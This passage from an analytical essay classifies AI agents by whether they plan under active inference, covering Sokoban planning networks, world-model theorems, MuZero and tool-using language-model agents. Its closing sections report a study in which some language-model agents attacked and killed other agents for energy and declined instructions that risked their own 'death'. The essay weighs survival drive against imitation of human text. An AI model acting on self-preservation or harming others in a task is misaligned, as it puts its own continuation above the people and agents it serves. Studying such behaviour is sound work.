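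Some active inference agents are also reactive. *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference* (Paul, Isomura and Razi, 2024) compares an agent that plans by expected free energy with one that learns a direct mapping from states to actions. The paper calls the second method "counterfactual learning", although it involves no planning when the agent acts. Both methods come from the same free-energy mathematics, but only the planner compares actions. The agent with the mapping did better at balancing a pole on a moving cart, where quick reactions are enough. In a maze with 900 states, where the shortest route was 47 steps and random movement took about 9,000, the planner learned to find its way within ten episodes, while the agent with the mapping needed many more.

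### Plans in a model-free network

"Model-free" describes how engineers set up the training. A large network might still build a model of its own if that helped it collect reward. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a model in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless move can leave a box permanently stuck. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries activity forward from step to step. It had three layers, ran three rounds of internal computation per move and trained on 250 million moves.

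The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a feature from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activity far outperformed probes given only the board. Together, the predictions from the network's activity usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

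A readable plan might have no influence on the agent's moves, so the researchers changed it. They built 200 boards on which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 on which it could push a box along either. The agent normally chose the short one. They then added activity that stood for "never" along the short route and for the direction that began the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table gives the percentage of boards that the agent solved by the long route:

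| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the gap is large in most columns. The agent's moves therefore depend on the routes in its activity.

That alone would not make it a planner, because a network could recognise a type of board and recall a route for it. Two other results count against this explanation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, its internal routes became better predictions of its later moves. The agent also seemed to try an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one. This last result is the weakest part of the study because the evidence for it is mostly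 selected examples.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) strengthen it in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by working out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that also learned without a model. Some of its connections encode how each move changes position, which is part of a model of the game. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route fails, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can take over.

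These networks choose by predicted consequences, and their search from the targets resembles the inductive planning that Friston and colleagues reserve for intentional agents. We cannot tell from Sokoban whether they also meet the strict definition of adaptive active inference. The player sees the whole board and the result of every move is certain, so a player who knows the rules learns nothing from any move. Information gain is then zero, and expected free energy ranks plans in the same order as expected cost.

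Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What a general agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader theorem about agents that accept many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and that its rules do not change. If the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate, an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone how likely each action is to lead to each state.

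The proof does this by having the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a robot must push a door ten times, and each push has a 70 per cent chance of opening it. The robot can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is below 7 and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7, because the door then has a 0.62 probability of opening at most 7 times. An observer who sees only this switch can infer that the door opens between roughly 65 and 74 per cent of the time.

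For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, the theorem guarantees

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals with 10 sub-goals, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

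The theorem does not cover a Q-learner with a single fixed reward, because such an agent accepts only one goal. It also does not cover agents that are good only at goals they can reach with their next action. Their choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities, as Richens and colleagues prove.

A bigger limitation for classification is that, as Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that a policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses the model to plan. An observer could extract a model even from a factory-made table of the best action for every goal. A device with such a table would compare nothing, like the heating controller with its stored schedules. Such a table becomes less plausible as goals get longer, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with n. An agent that handles a wide range of long goals is probably computing something,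 though the theorem doesn't specify what.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they see only in part. But in that proof the agent can move at random after its first action, so only the first action requires any knowledge. The extension also requires goals that refer to the real state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that always sees the same thing can perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the world.

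In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any realistic agent is good at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent that always responds to the same state and goal in the same way will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, such as whether clicking a button submits an order. For a transition probability of 0.5, ten sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.05, their bound on the error is 0.06, compared with 0.24 from the earlier theorem. However, their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so an assessor can use it to confirm that an agent is right about a known transition but not to discover an unknown one.

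### Planning with a learned world model

Some agents learn an explicit model, so nobody has to search for one. But "world model" is a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for models that predict the results of actions, for video generators and for learned simulators, and one can even view an ordinary policy as containing a world model. An agent's classification depends on what its model does when the agent chooses an action.

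MuZero, which DeepMind built to play board games and Atari games, simulates different sequences of moves with its learned model and picks the move with the best predicted long-run result. Its memory therefore contains predictions for moves that it rejects. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, can control a robot arm by predicting the results of candidate movements and selecting those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. Meta trained it on video and robot recordings without any reward, but it belongs with MuZero because it also compares the predicted results of different actions.

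Dreamer, another family of agents, learns a policy from episodes simulated by its model. When it acts, it follows that policy without simulating its options, so predicted consequences shape the policy only during training. If someone changed the model's predictions just before the agent acted, Dreamer's choice need not change, but MuZero's would.

### Reward and preferred observations

MuZero maximises reward, while an active inference agent tries to match a preferred distribution. Da Costa and colleagues worked out when this makes a difference. They turn reward into preference by giving each state s a preferred probability C(s) that grows exponentially with its reward R(s):

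C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

The parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers the most rewarding states. If the agent observes the state directly, expected free energy equals the expected surprisal under the preference distribution C minus the entropy of the predicted states. The agent therefore favors the action with the more uncertain outcome when two actions have equal expected surprisal.

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1, or gamble on a 40 per cent chance of 2 and otherwise get nothing. The gamble is worth 0.8 on average, so a reward maximiser refuses it. An active inference agent's choice depends on β:

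| β | Expected free energy of the certain reward | Expected free energy of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.93 | Gamble |
| 5 | 5.01 | 5.33 | Certain reward |

Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the plan with the least expected free energy also has the greatest expected reward. If several plans tie, active inference picks the one that leaves the widest range of future states open. If the agent cannot see the state directly, it also favours informative observations.

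The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions work and infers its situation exactly. Even then, the standard method is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. Suppose going right gives a reward of 0.8, while going left leads at random to one of two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The red button gives 1 in one room and the blue button gives 1 in the other. The standard method scores fixed sequences of actions. "Left, then red" and "left, then blue" each give 0.5 on average, so it goes right. An agent that plans to choose a button after seeing the room expects 1, so it goes left. A recursive version of the method, called sophisticated inference, can plan this way and maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

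As in the maze, an agent may visit a cue under either approach. The approaches differ when the agent can't use the information, or when getting it loses more reward than it brings in. Many designers of reinforcement-learning agents also add a bonus for exploring. If a model-based agent adds its expected information gain to its expected reward, with suitable weights, it ranks actions exactly as it would by expected free energy. It then meets the strict definition, even if its designers didn't know about active inference. A Q-learner with a stored bonus for novelty doesn't meet it, because it still doesn't predict outcomes.

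### Rewards tied to internal needs

A Sokoban agent that traps every box loses reward, but nothing happens to the network. Most reinforcement learning is like this, because the designer chooses a reward that does not affect whether the agent continues to exist.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning ties reward to the agent's internal state. As *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) explains, the agent monitors variables such as its energy level, each with a set point, and its "drive" grows as these variables move away from their set points. The reward is proportional to the fall in drive. Suppose a simulated animal has a set point of 10 units of energy. If it has 4 units and eats a meal worth 5, its drive falls from 6 to 1 and it receives a reward of 5. If it eats the same meal when it has 9 units, its drive rises from 1 to 4 and the reward is −3.

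Keramati and Gutkin, who introduced the approach, showed that maximising discounted reward is then the same as minimising discounted drive, according to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021). The reason takes one line of algebra. If the reward at each step is the drive before it minus the drive after it, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

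The agent cannot change its starting drive D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the later drives. A set point therefore works much like a preferred observation.

Homeostatic reward brings reinforcement learning closer to survival, but an agent that has it need not have foresight or maintain itself. It can use Q-learning, for example, which gives it no foresight. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) presents the approach as a step towards a biological "self-autonomous agent", but when a simulated animal starves, its program remains on the disk and can be run again. A robot that rewarded itself for staying charged would have more at stake, since it would stop running if its battery ran out. By Nave's criterion, it would still resemble the grid control centre more than a cell, because its activity would not rebuild its parts.

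### Verdicts by architecture

| Agent | Does it compare predicted results when it acts? | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | No | Mere |
| Deep Q-learning | Not by design | Mere, unless inspection finds plans |
| Active inference with a stored mapping | No | Mere |
| Recurrent Sokoban network | Yes, on the internal evidence | Planner; the game cannot show whether it meets the strict definition |
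| Dreamer | Not by design, though it uses predictions in training | Mere when acting, unless inspection finds plans |
| MuZero | Yes, by design | Planner outside the strict definition |
| Model-based agent that scores reward and information gain | Yes, by design | Adaptive |
| Homeostatic agent | Depends on how it learns and chooses | The same as an agent with that method and an ordinary reward |

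The placement of a network that learns to plan also depends on when in its training someone examines it. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more extra puzzles it solved when given time to think. An early copy belongs lower on the scale than the finished agent, even though both have the same architecture and reward.

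## Placing language-model agents that use tools

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To turn one into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program, called a harness, that sends it text, carries out any commands in its reply, and adds the results to the text for the next round. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

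### Four things people call the agent

People use "the agent" for at least four different systems, and the choice of boundary changes the verdict:

| System | What it includes | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | The fixed weights | A predictor with no actions of its own |
| One conversation | The network and the text so far | Mere, unless there is evidence that it compares replies |
| Loop with tools and memory | The network, harness, tools and stored notes | A planner wherever tests show that predicted results change its choices; mere otherwise |
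| Deployment | All of these, plus servers, power supply and staff | A planner, mainly because its staff plan |

The network by itself is like a tide clock in that it forecasts, in this case the next token. Something else has to pick a token and feed it back, which happens at every step of a conversation. The user's answer also depends on what the network wrote, so the system could in principle select replies by what they would lead to. A tool-use loop adds results that don't depend on anyone answering, such as whether a command works.

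The deployment involves planning, because engineers forecast demand and order more servers. But counting the engineers as part of the system makes it a planner too easily, as counting the driver did for the route planner. An assessor who wants to know about the software should therefore test the loop without the engineers.

The deployment also comes closest to maintaining itself, since it earns money that pays for power and repairs. The other three stay intact when they stop running, because the weights and notes remain on a disk.

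### The loop that was missing in 2023

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that language models already fitted active inference, except that they hardly ever "perceived" the effects of their actions. The paper treated a model's output as its active states, because people publish it, follow plans in it and pass it to other software. It treated text on the internet, which later ends up in training data, as the model's sensory states. This feedback was rare because developers trained a new generation only about once a year.

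That slow loop can reduce surprisal without anyone comparing actions. If half of all recipes call a good crust "crisp" and the other half "crunchy", the best possible forecast of that word has an average surprisal of 0.69 nats. If recipes written by language models then shift the balance to 90 and 10 per cent, the next model can reduce the average to 0.33 nats. The model and the text have moved towards each other, rather like Huygens's clocks, and this would be mere active inference.

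Tool use gives agents much faster feedback on their actions. An agent can now list the files in a folder and read the result a second later. Kulveit and colleagues had counted web search and learning within a conversation as minimal versions of this feedback, but noted that neither carried what happened in use back into training. That is still true of many agents. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that feedback from tools reaches the weights only if developers train on records of what agents did. For classification, the fast feedback matters more than feedback that reaches the weights, because any comparison of actions has to happen while the agent is acting.

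Kulveit and colleagues also observed that a model's output becomes part of its own input, and compared this to the delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. The sampling step picks each word, and its choice affects the network only when the word is fed back as input. This pattern of influence is close to a strange particle's, but most agents pick their words partly at random, so whether an agent is predictable enough to count as a strange particle could depend on a sampling setting.

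### Meaning without action

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that a faster loop at the time of use would not be enough, because how a model learned also matters. Organisms learn by acting on the world and predicting what they will sense as a result, so their actions constantly test their models. Generative AI learns passively, from data that others produced. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that active testing is essential to genuine understanding, and that acting to stay alive gives organisms a "sense of mattering" that their later knowledge builds on.

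Kulveit and colleagues replied that the difference was one of degree and might mostly disappear as the loop tightened. The online post *critique of some recent philosophy of llms minds* argues that using language is already a way of acting on the world, so a language user is never merely passive.

Van Duijn and colleagues collect further replies. Much of the meaning of "prime number" lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can supply. People can also refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. The evidence is mixed. Models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that matches human colour perception. But GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, which suggests a shallower grasp of the task than a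 person would have.

An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it gets feedback on the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues accept that this weakens the case against language models. They add that the feedback is mostly text and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether it changes the model's representations. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) have since discussed, in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, how developers might train robots and other embodied systems through physical and social interaction.

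The dispute matters less for classification than it might seem. Someone who has only read about a poison can still avoid it because of what it would do, and a model that learned from manuals that deletion is permanent can use that prediction too. The theorem on general agents also applies regardless of how an agent became competent. Passive training is a reason to expect gaps in an agent's predictions, but it doesn't show that the agent makes none.

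### Freeing disk space

A user asks an agent to free space on a nearly full server. The agent finds a large folder called "old_runs". It can delete the folder at once, leave it alone, or list the files before deciding.

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, give a rule for such cases. Looking first is worthwhile if

R(now) − E[R(after looking)] > λc

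where R is the expected loss from the best action available, E averages over what the agent might find, c is the cost of looking and λ converts that cost into the same units as the loss.

In this example, the penalty is 100 for deleting files that somebody needs, 5 for leaving the disk full, and 0.5 for listing the files. For simplicity, the listing always shows whether anyone needs the files. If there is a backup, the penalty for deleting needed files is only 2, for the trouble of restoring them.

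| Chance that somebody needs the files | Backup? | Delete at once | Leave alone | List first, then decide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | No | 10 | 5 | 1.00 | List |
| 1 per cent | No | 1 | 5 | 0.55 | List |
| 0.1 per cent | No | 0.1 | 5 | 0.51 | Delete |
| 10 per cent | Yes | 0.2 | 5 | 0.70 | Delete |

Listing the files before deleting them is weak evidence of foresight, because manuals and forums often advise checking first and an agent could follow that advice out of habit. It would be better evidence if the agent checked in the first two cases and deleted at once in the others, especially if the cases differed only in a note about backups somewhere in the documentation.

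A needless check is harder to interpret, because an agent with a habit of checking would list the files even when there is a backup, and an agent that minimises expected free energy might do so too. The second agent would learn whether anyone needs the files, which is worth up to 0.33 nats.

Many deletion commands also offer a trial run, which prints what the command would delete without deleting anything. Unlike a list of the files in the folder, this output gives the agent a prediction about its own action. If the agent uses that prediction to decide, the loop as a whole selects actions by their consequences, even if only the tool did any predicting.

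The prediction is a few lines of text, so an assessor can easily test whether the agent uses it by adding a line showing that the command would also delete the user's thesis. If the agent still runs the command, it is not using the prediction to decide what to do.

### Changing what a command does

The assessor can also alter the tools themselves, as with the crossed passages in the maze. For example, a server might have two commands, "stow" and "purge". On an ordinary machine, stow moves files to a second disk and purge destroys them. On the altered machine, operators wipe the second disk every night, and purge saves a copy to tape. These two changes are documented on separate pages, and no single page identifies the command that keeps files safe, so the agent has to combine several facts to work it out.

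| User's request | Machine | Agent that predicts results | Agent that goes by command names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free space but keep the files | Ordinary | Stow | Stow |
| Free space but keep the files | Altered | Purge | Stow |
| Destroy the files | Ordinary | Purge | Purge |
| Destroy the files | Altered | Stow | Purge |

As in the maze, the assessor should count only the agent's first command and use many machines with different rules. If the agent stops to ask the user whether the documentation is right, which is often sensible, the assessor should treat that as a separate outcome.

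An agent could pass by working out the effect of one command and ignoring the other. To check for this, a tester can make both commands keep the files safe, with stow taking an hour and purge two hours, and then cut purge's time to one minute. Stow has not changed, so an agent that switches to purge must have taken purge's results into account. Changing stow's time instead shows whether the agent also considers stow's results.

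### What researchers have found inside the models

There is little direct evidence that agents predict the results of their tool calls. Van Duijn and colleagues tabulate research on "world models" at three levels: what a system does, what its internal activity encodes, and whether that activity affects what it does. They cite work at all three levels for language models on their own, but for agents studied in interaction they describe the behavioural evidence as sparse and list nothing at the other two levels. In the behavioural studies they cite, a planning program used a language model as its simulator, so the program did the comparing.

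Some research on bare models is still relevant. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The researchers could reconstruct the board from the network's activity, and when they edited the network's internal representation of the board, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The network therefore had a model of the board and used it to make predictions. But it wasn't choosing moves in order to win, so it had no goal for which to compare them.

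Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found something closer to planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. As the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted a different one, the second line changed. So the model had represented the second line's last word in advance and used it to shape the words before it.

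No plan appeared in the text at that stage, so planning can happen without appearing in written reasoning. An assessor who finds no comparison of "delete" with "list" in an agent's notes therefore cannot conclude that the agent made none. A written plan is also poor evidence that the agent compared the options. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models' statements often fit badly with their later actions as agents, and an agent could write "I will check first to avoid losing data" because such sentences are common.

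Planning a couplet still differs from predicting the result of a tool call, because the model writes the second line itself and so controls whether its plan comes true, whereas a server may respond in ways it did not expect. Predictions that are accurate in familiar situations can also fail in unfamiliar ones. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. The models' performance collapsed when the researchers introduced unlikely but valid detours, and the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets. An agent that has seen thousands of ordinary deletions might be similarly unreliable on an altered machine.

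### Asking good questions

Dutta and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on a version of Twenty Questions in which each model had to identify a hidden item from a table by asking about one listed attribute at a time. Some tables listed 25 or 100 places, cars or animals with yes-or-no attributes. Others listed 100, 200 or 300 items and eight attributes with up to five values each, and the researchers used 30 hidden items for each of these three sizes. They switched off all tools and compared each model with a program that had worked out the best possible sequence of questions.

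The models narrowed down the candidates but needed more questions than the program did. A yes-or-no question that splits 100 items evenly provides one bit of information, while one that splits them 90 to 10 provides 0.47 bits on average, so a search with poorly balanced questions tends to take more of them.

The models may still have been comparing questions despite this shortfall. Dutta and colleagues explain that even an agent that always picks the question with the most expected information can need more than the minimum number, because it looks only one question ahead. The game also leaves out the decision that matters on the server, whether to ask first or act right away, since each run continued until one item remained or no question could separate the rest. As future work, they suggest a version with tools to test whether agents ask for missing information before they make a tool call.

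### Active inference in the harness

Some researchers add a program to compare actions rather than relying on the language model to do it. In *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems*, Prakki (2024) placed an explicit active inference agent above a research assistant built from language models. At each step, the agent can do nothing, select one of 33 prompt combinations or run one of 11 searches, and it scores two-step plans by expected free energy. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates the results for qualities such as accuracy and relevance, and these ratings are the agent's observations.

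The agent's model at first treats all ratings as equally likely whatever the agent does. Its preferences therefore don't favour any option, and it has to choose mainly by what it could learn. As the model improves, the agent's choices come to depend mainly on the strong preferences that Prakki gave it. This fits the reported behaviour, which moved from gathering information to testing particular prompts.

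The way the combined system is built makes it adaptive when it selects prompts and searches. This doesn't show that the language models it uses are adaptive, because they could write their answers without comparing anything.

Dutta and colleagues applied the same idea to clarifying questions. A user wants a product description but has not specified its tone, length or format. A program decides which of these to ask about, and the language model then writes the description. The first question costs 24 tokens, the second 48 and the third 72. The program weights each attribute by how much it matters, multiplies by the remaining uncertainty in bits, divides by the cost, and stops when the score falls below 0.01:

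| Question | Weight | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.00 | 24 | 0.042 |
| Length | 0.60 | 48 | 0.013 |
| Tone | 0.25 | 72 | 0.003 |

The program therefore asks about format and length, then stops. On 24 new tasks, 9 of the resulting descriptions met the requirements, compared with 1 when the program asked nothing, and average token use rose from about 112 to 219. A question about tone would have provided just as much information, but it could not have improved the result because the automatic checker ignored tone. A program that gave all information equal weight would have had no reason to put tone last.

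In another experiment, the program had to find the best of six prompts for answering science questions. One of its selection rules is called "expected free energy", but it mixes expected information with expected improvement and reduces the weight on information according to a fixed schedule. An assessor applying the strict definition of adaptive active inference would have to check the formula as well as the name.

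*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) proposes the reverse arrangement, in which a language model supplies the world model inside an active inference agent. Wen argues that current systems have a "grounded-agency gap", meaning they cannot form, revise and pursue their own goals as circumstances change. For example, an AI laboratory assistant told to finish a test efficiently might pour in concentrated base when the sample turns acidic. An active inference agent that prefers to avoid spills would measure the acidity before carefully adding the base.

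The proposal would produce a system that compares actions by expected free energy, but it does less to close the gap, because someone still has to include the preference against spills, just as they would otherwise have to include a penalty for spills in the reward.

### Agents without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) bears on whether an agent would do anything to keep itself going if nobody gave it a goal. The study ran six models three times each for ten cycles. The models had a memory store and could send messages to a human operator. They were told in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted.

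The agent gave itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on itself in four, and wrote philosophy about its own nature in seven. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 gave themselves projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. In one run, o3 designed an ant-inspired search algorithm, wrote code for it that it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

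In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its stored description of itself instead. This at least shows an agent stating a prediction about its own action that could turn out wrong.

Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and model architecture, not genuine self-awareness. They are also weak evidence about persistence, because nothing in the set-up could run out and nothing the agents did could end a run early. The prompt was not neutral either, since it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore.

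### Agents that can starve

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) studies agents that die when their energy runs out. The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid, where moving uses two units of energy, staying put uses one, and food provides 50. They can also share energy, reproduce, which uses 150 units, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt does not give them survival as a goal.

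The agents were good at finding food but did not consistently conserve energy. GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped exploring once they had plenty, whereas GPT-4o agents continued even though moving used twice as much energy as staying still. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced with just over the required 150 units of energy, which left them with almost none and would be a strange choice for an agent that prioritized its own survival.

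Two harsher experiments tested survival more directly. In one, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In the other, agents had instructions to fetch treasure, and the prompt warned that the poison in the way would soon kill them. The table gives the percentage of trials:

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the instruction despite the poison |
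|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 33 |

With a safe path to the treasure, every model followed the instruction in all trials except GPT-4o-mini, which managed half.

These percentages and the published standard deviations are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's fall from 83 to 17 per cent represents a drop from five attacks to one. If the added sentence about a game had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

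The pattern across models does not fit a common survival drive, although Masumori and Ikegami call the results evidence of "genuine survival instincts". An agent with a strong drive to persist should both take energy when it is starving and stay out of the poison. Only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and always walked into the poison, while GPT-4.1-mini never attacked and usually refused to cross the poison.

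### Drive, imitation or means to an end

Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Their prompts give a model plenty of similar material to continue. They tell agents that they can "attack and kill" others, and the status report lists each agent's parent, its descendants and the number of steps it has survived. Replacing "kill" with "eliminate" made little difference, but "eliminate" still suggests a fight for survival.

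An agent might also stay alive because it cannot finish its task otherwise. The poison experiment does not rule this out. Agents that followed the instruction advanced about seven squares on average, compared with 14 on the safe path, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure had no reason to cross, because it would have died before reaching it.

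Changing the situation could separate the three explanations:

| Change | Drive to persist | Imitation of text | Means to a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules in neutral words, such as a counter that ends the program at zero | Still avoids zero | Behaviour changes with the wording | Still avoids zero while the task is unfinished |
| The task is finished | Still avoids zero | Depends on how the prompt reads | Stops bothering |
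| Another copy can finish the task equally well | Still protects itself | Depends on how the prompt reads | Lets the copy take over |

Finding that an agent persists in order to complete a task would help most in classifying it. The agent would have to predict that the task would fail if it stopped, and change its behaviour when that prediction changed. Neither imitation nor a drive to persist requires such a prediction; a reflex away from danger would be enough for the drive. In all three cases, the agent would still not be self-maintaining in Nave's sense, because the model's weights survive when the agent starves.
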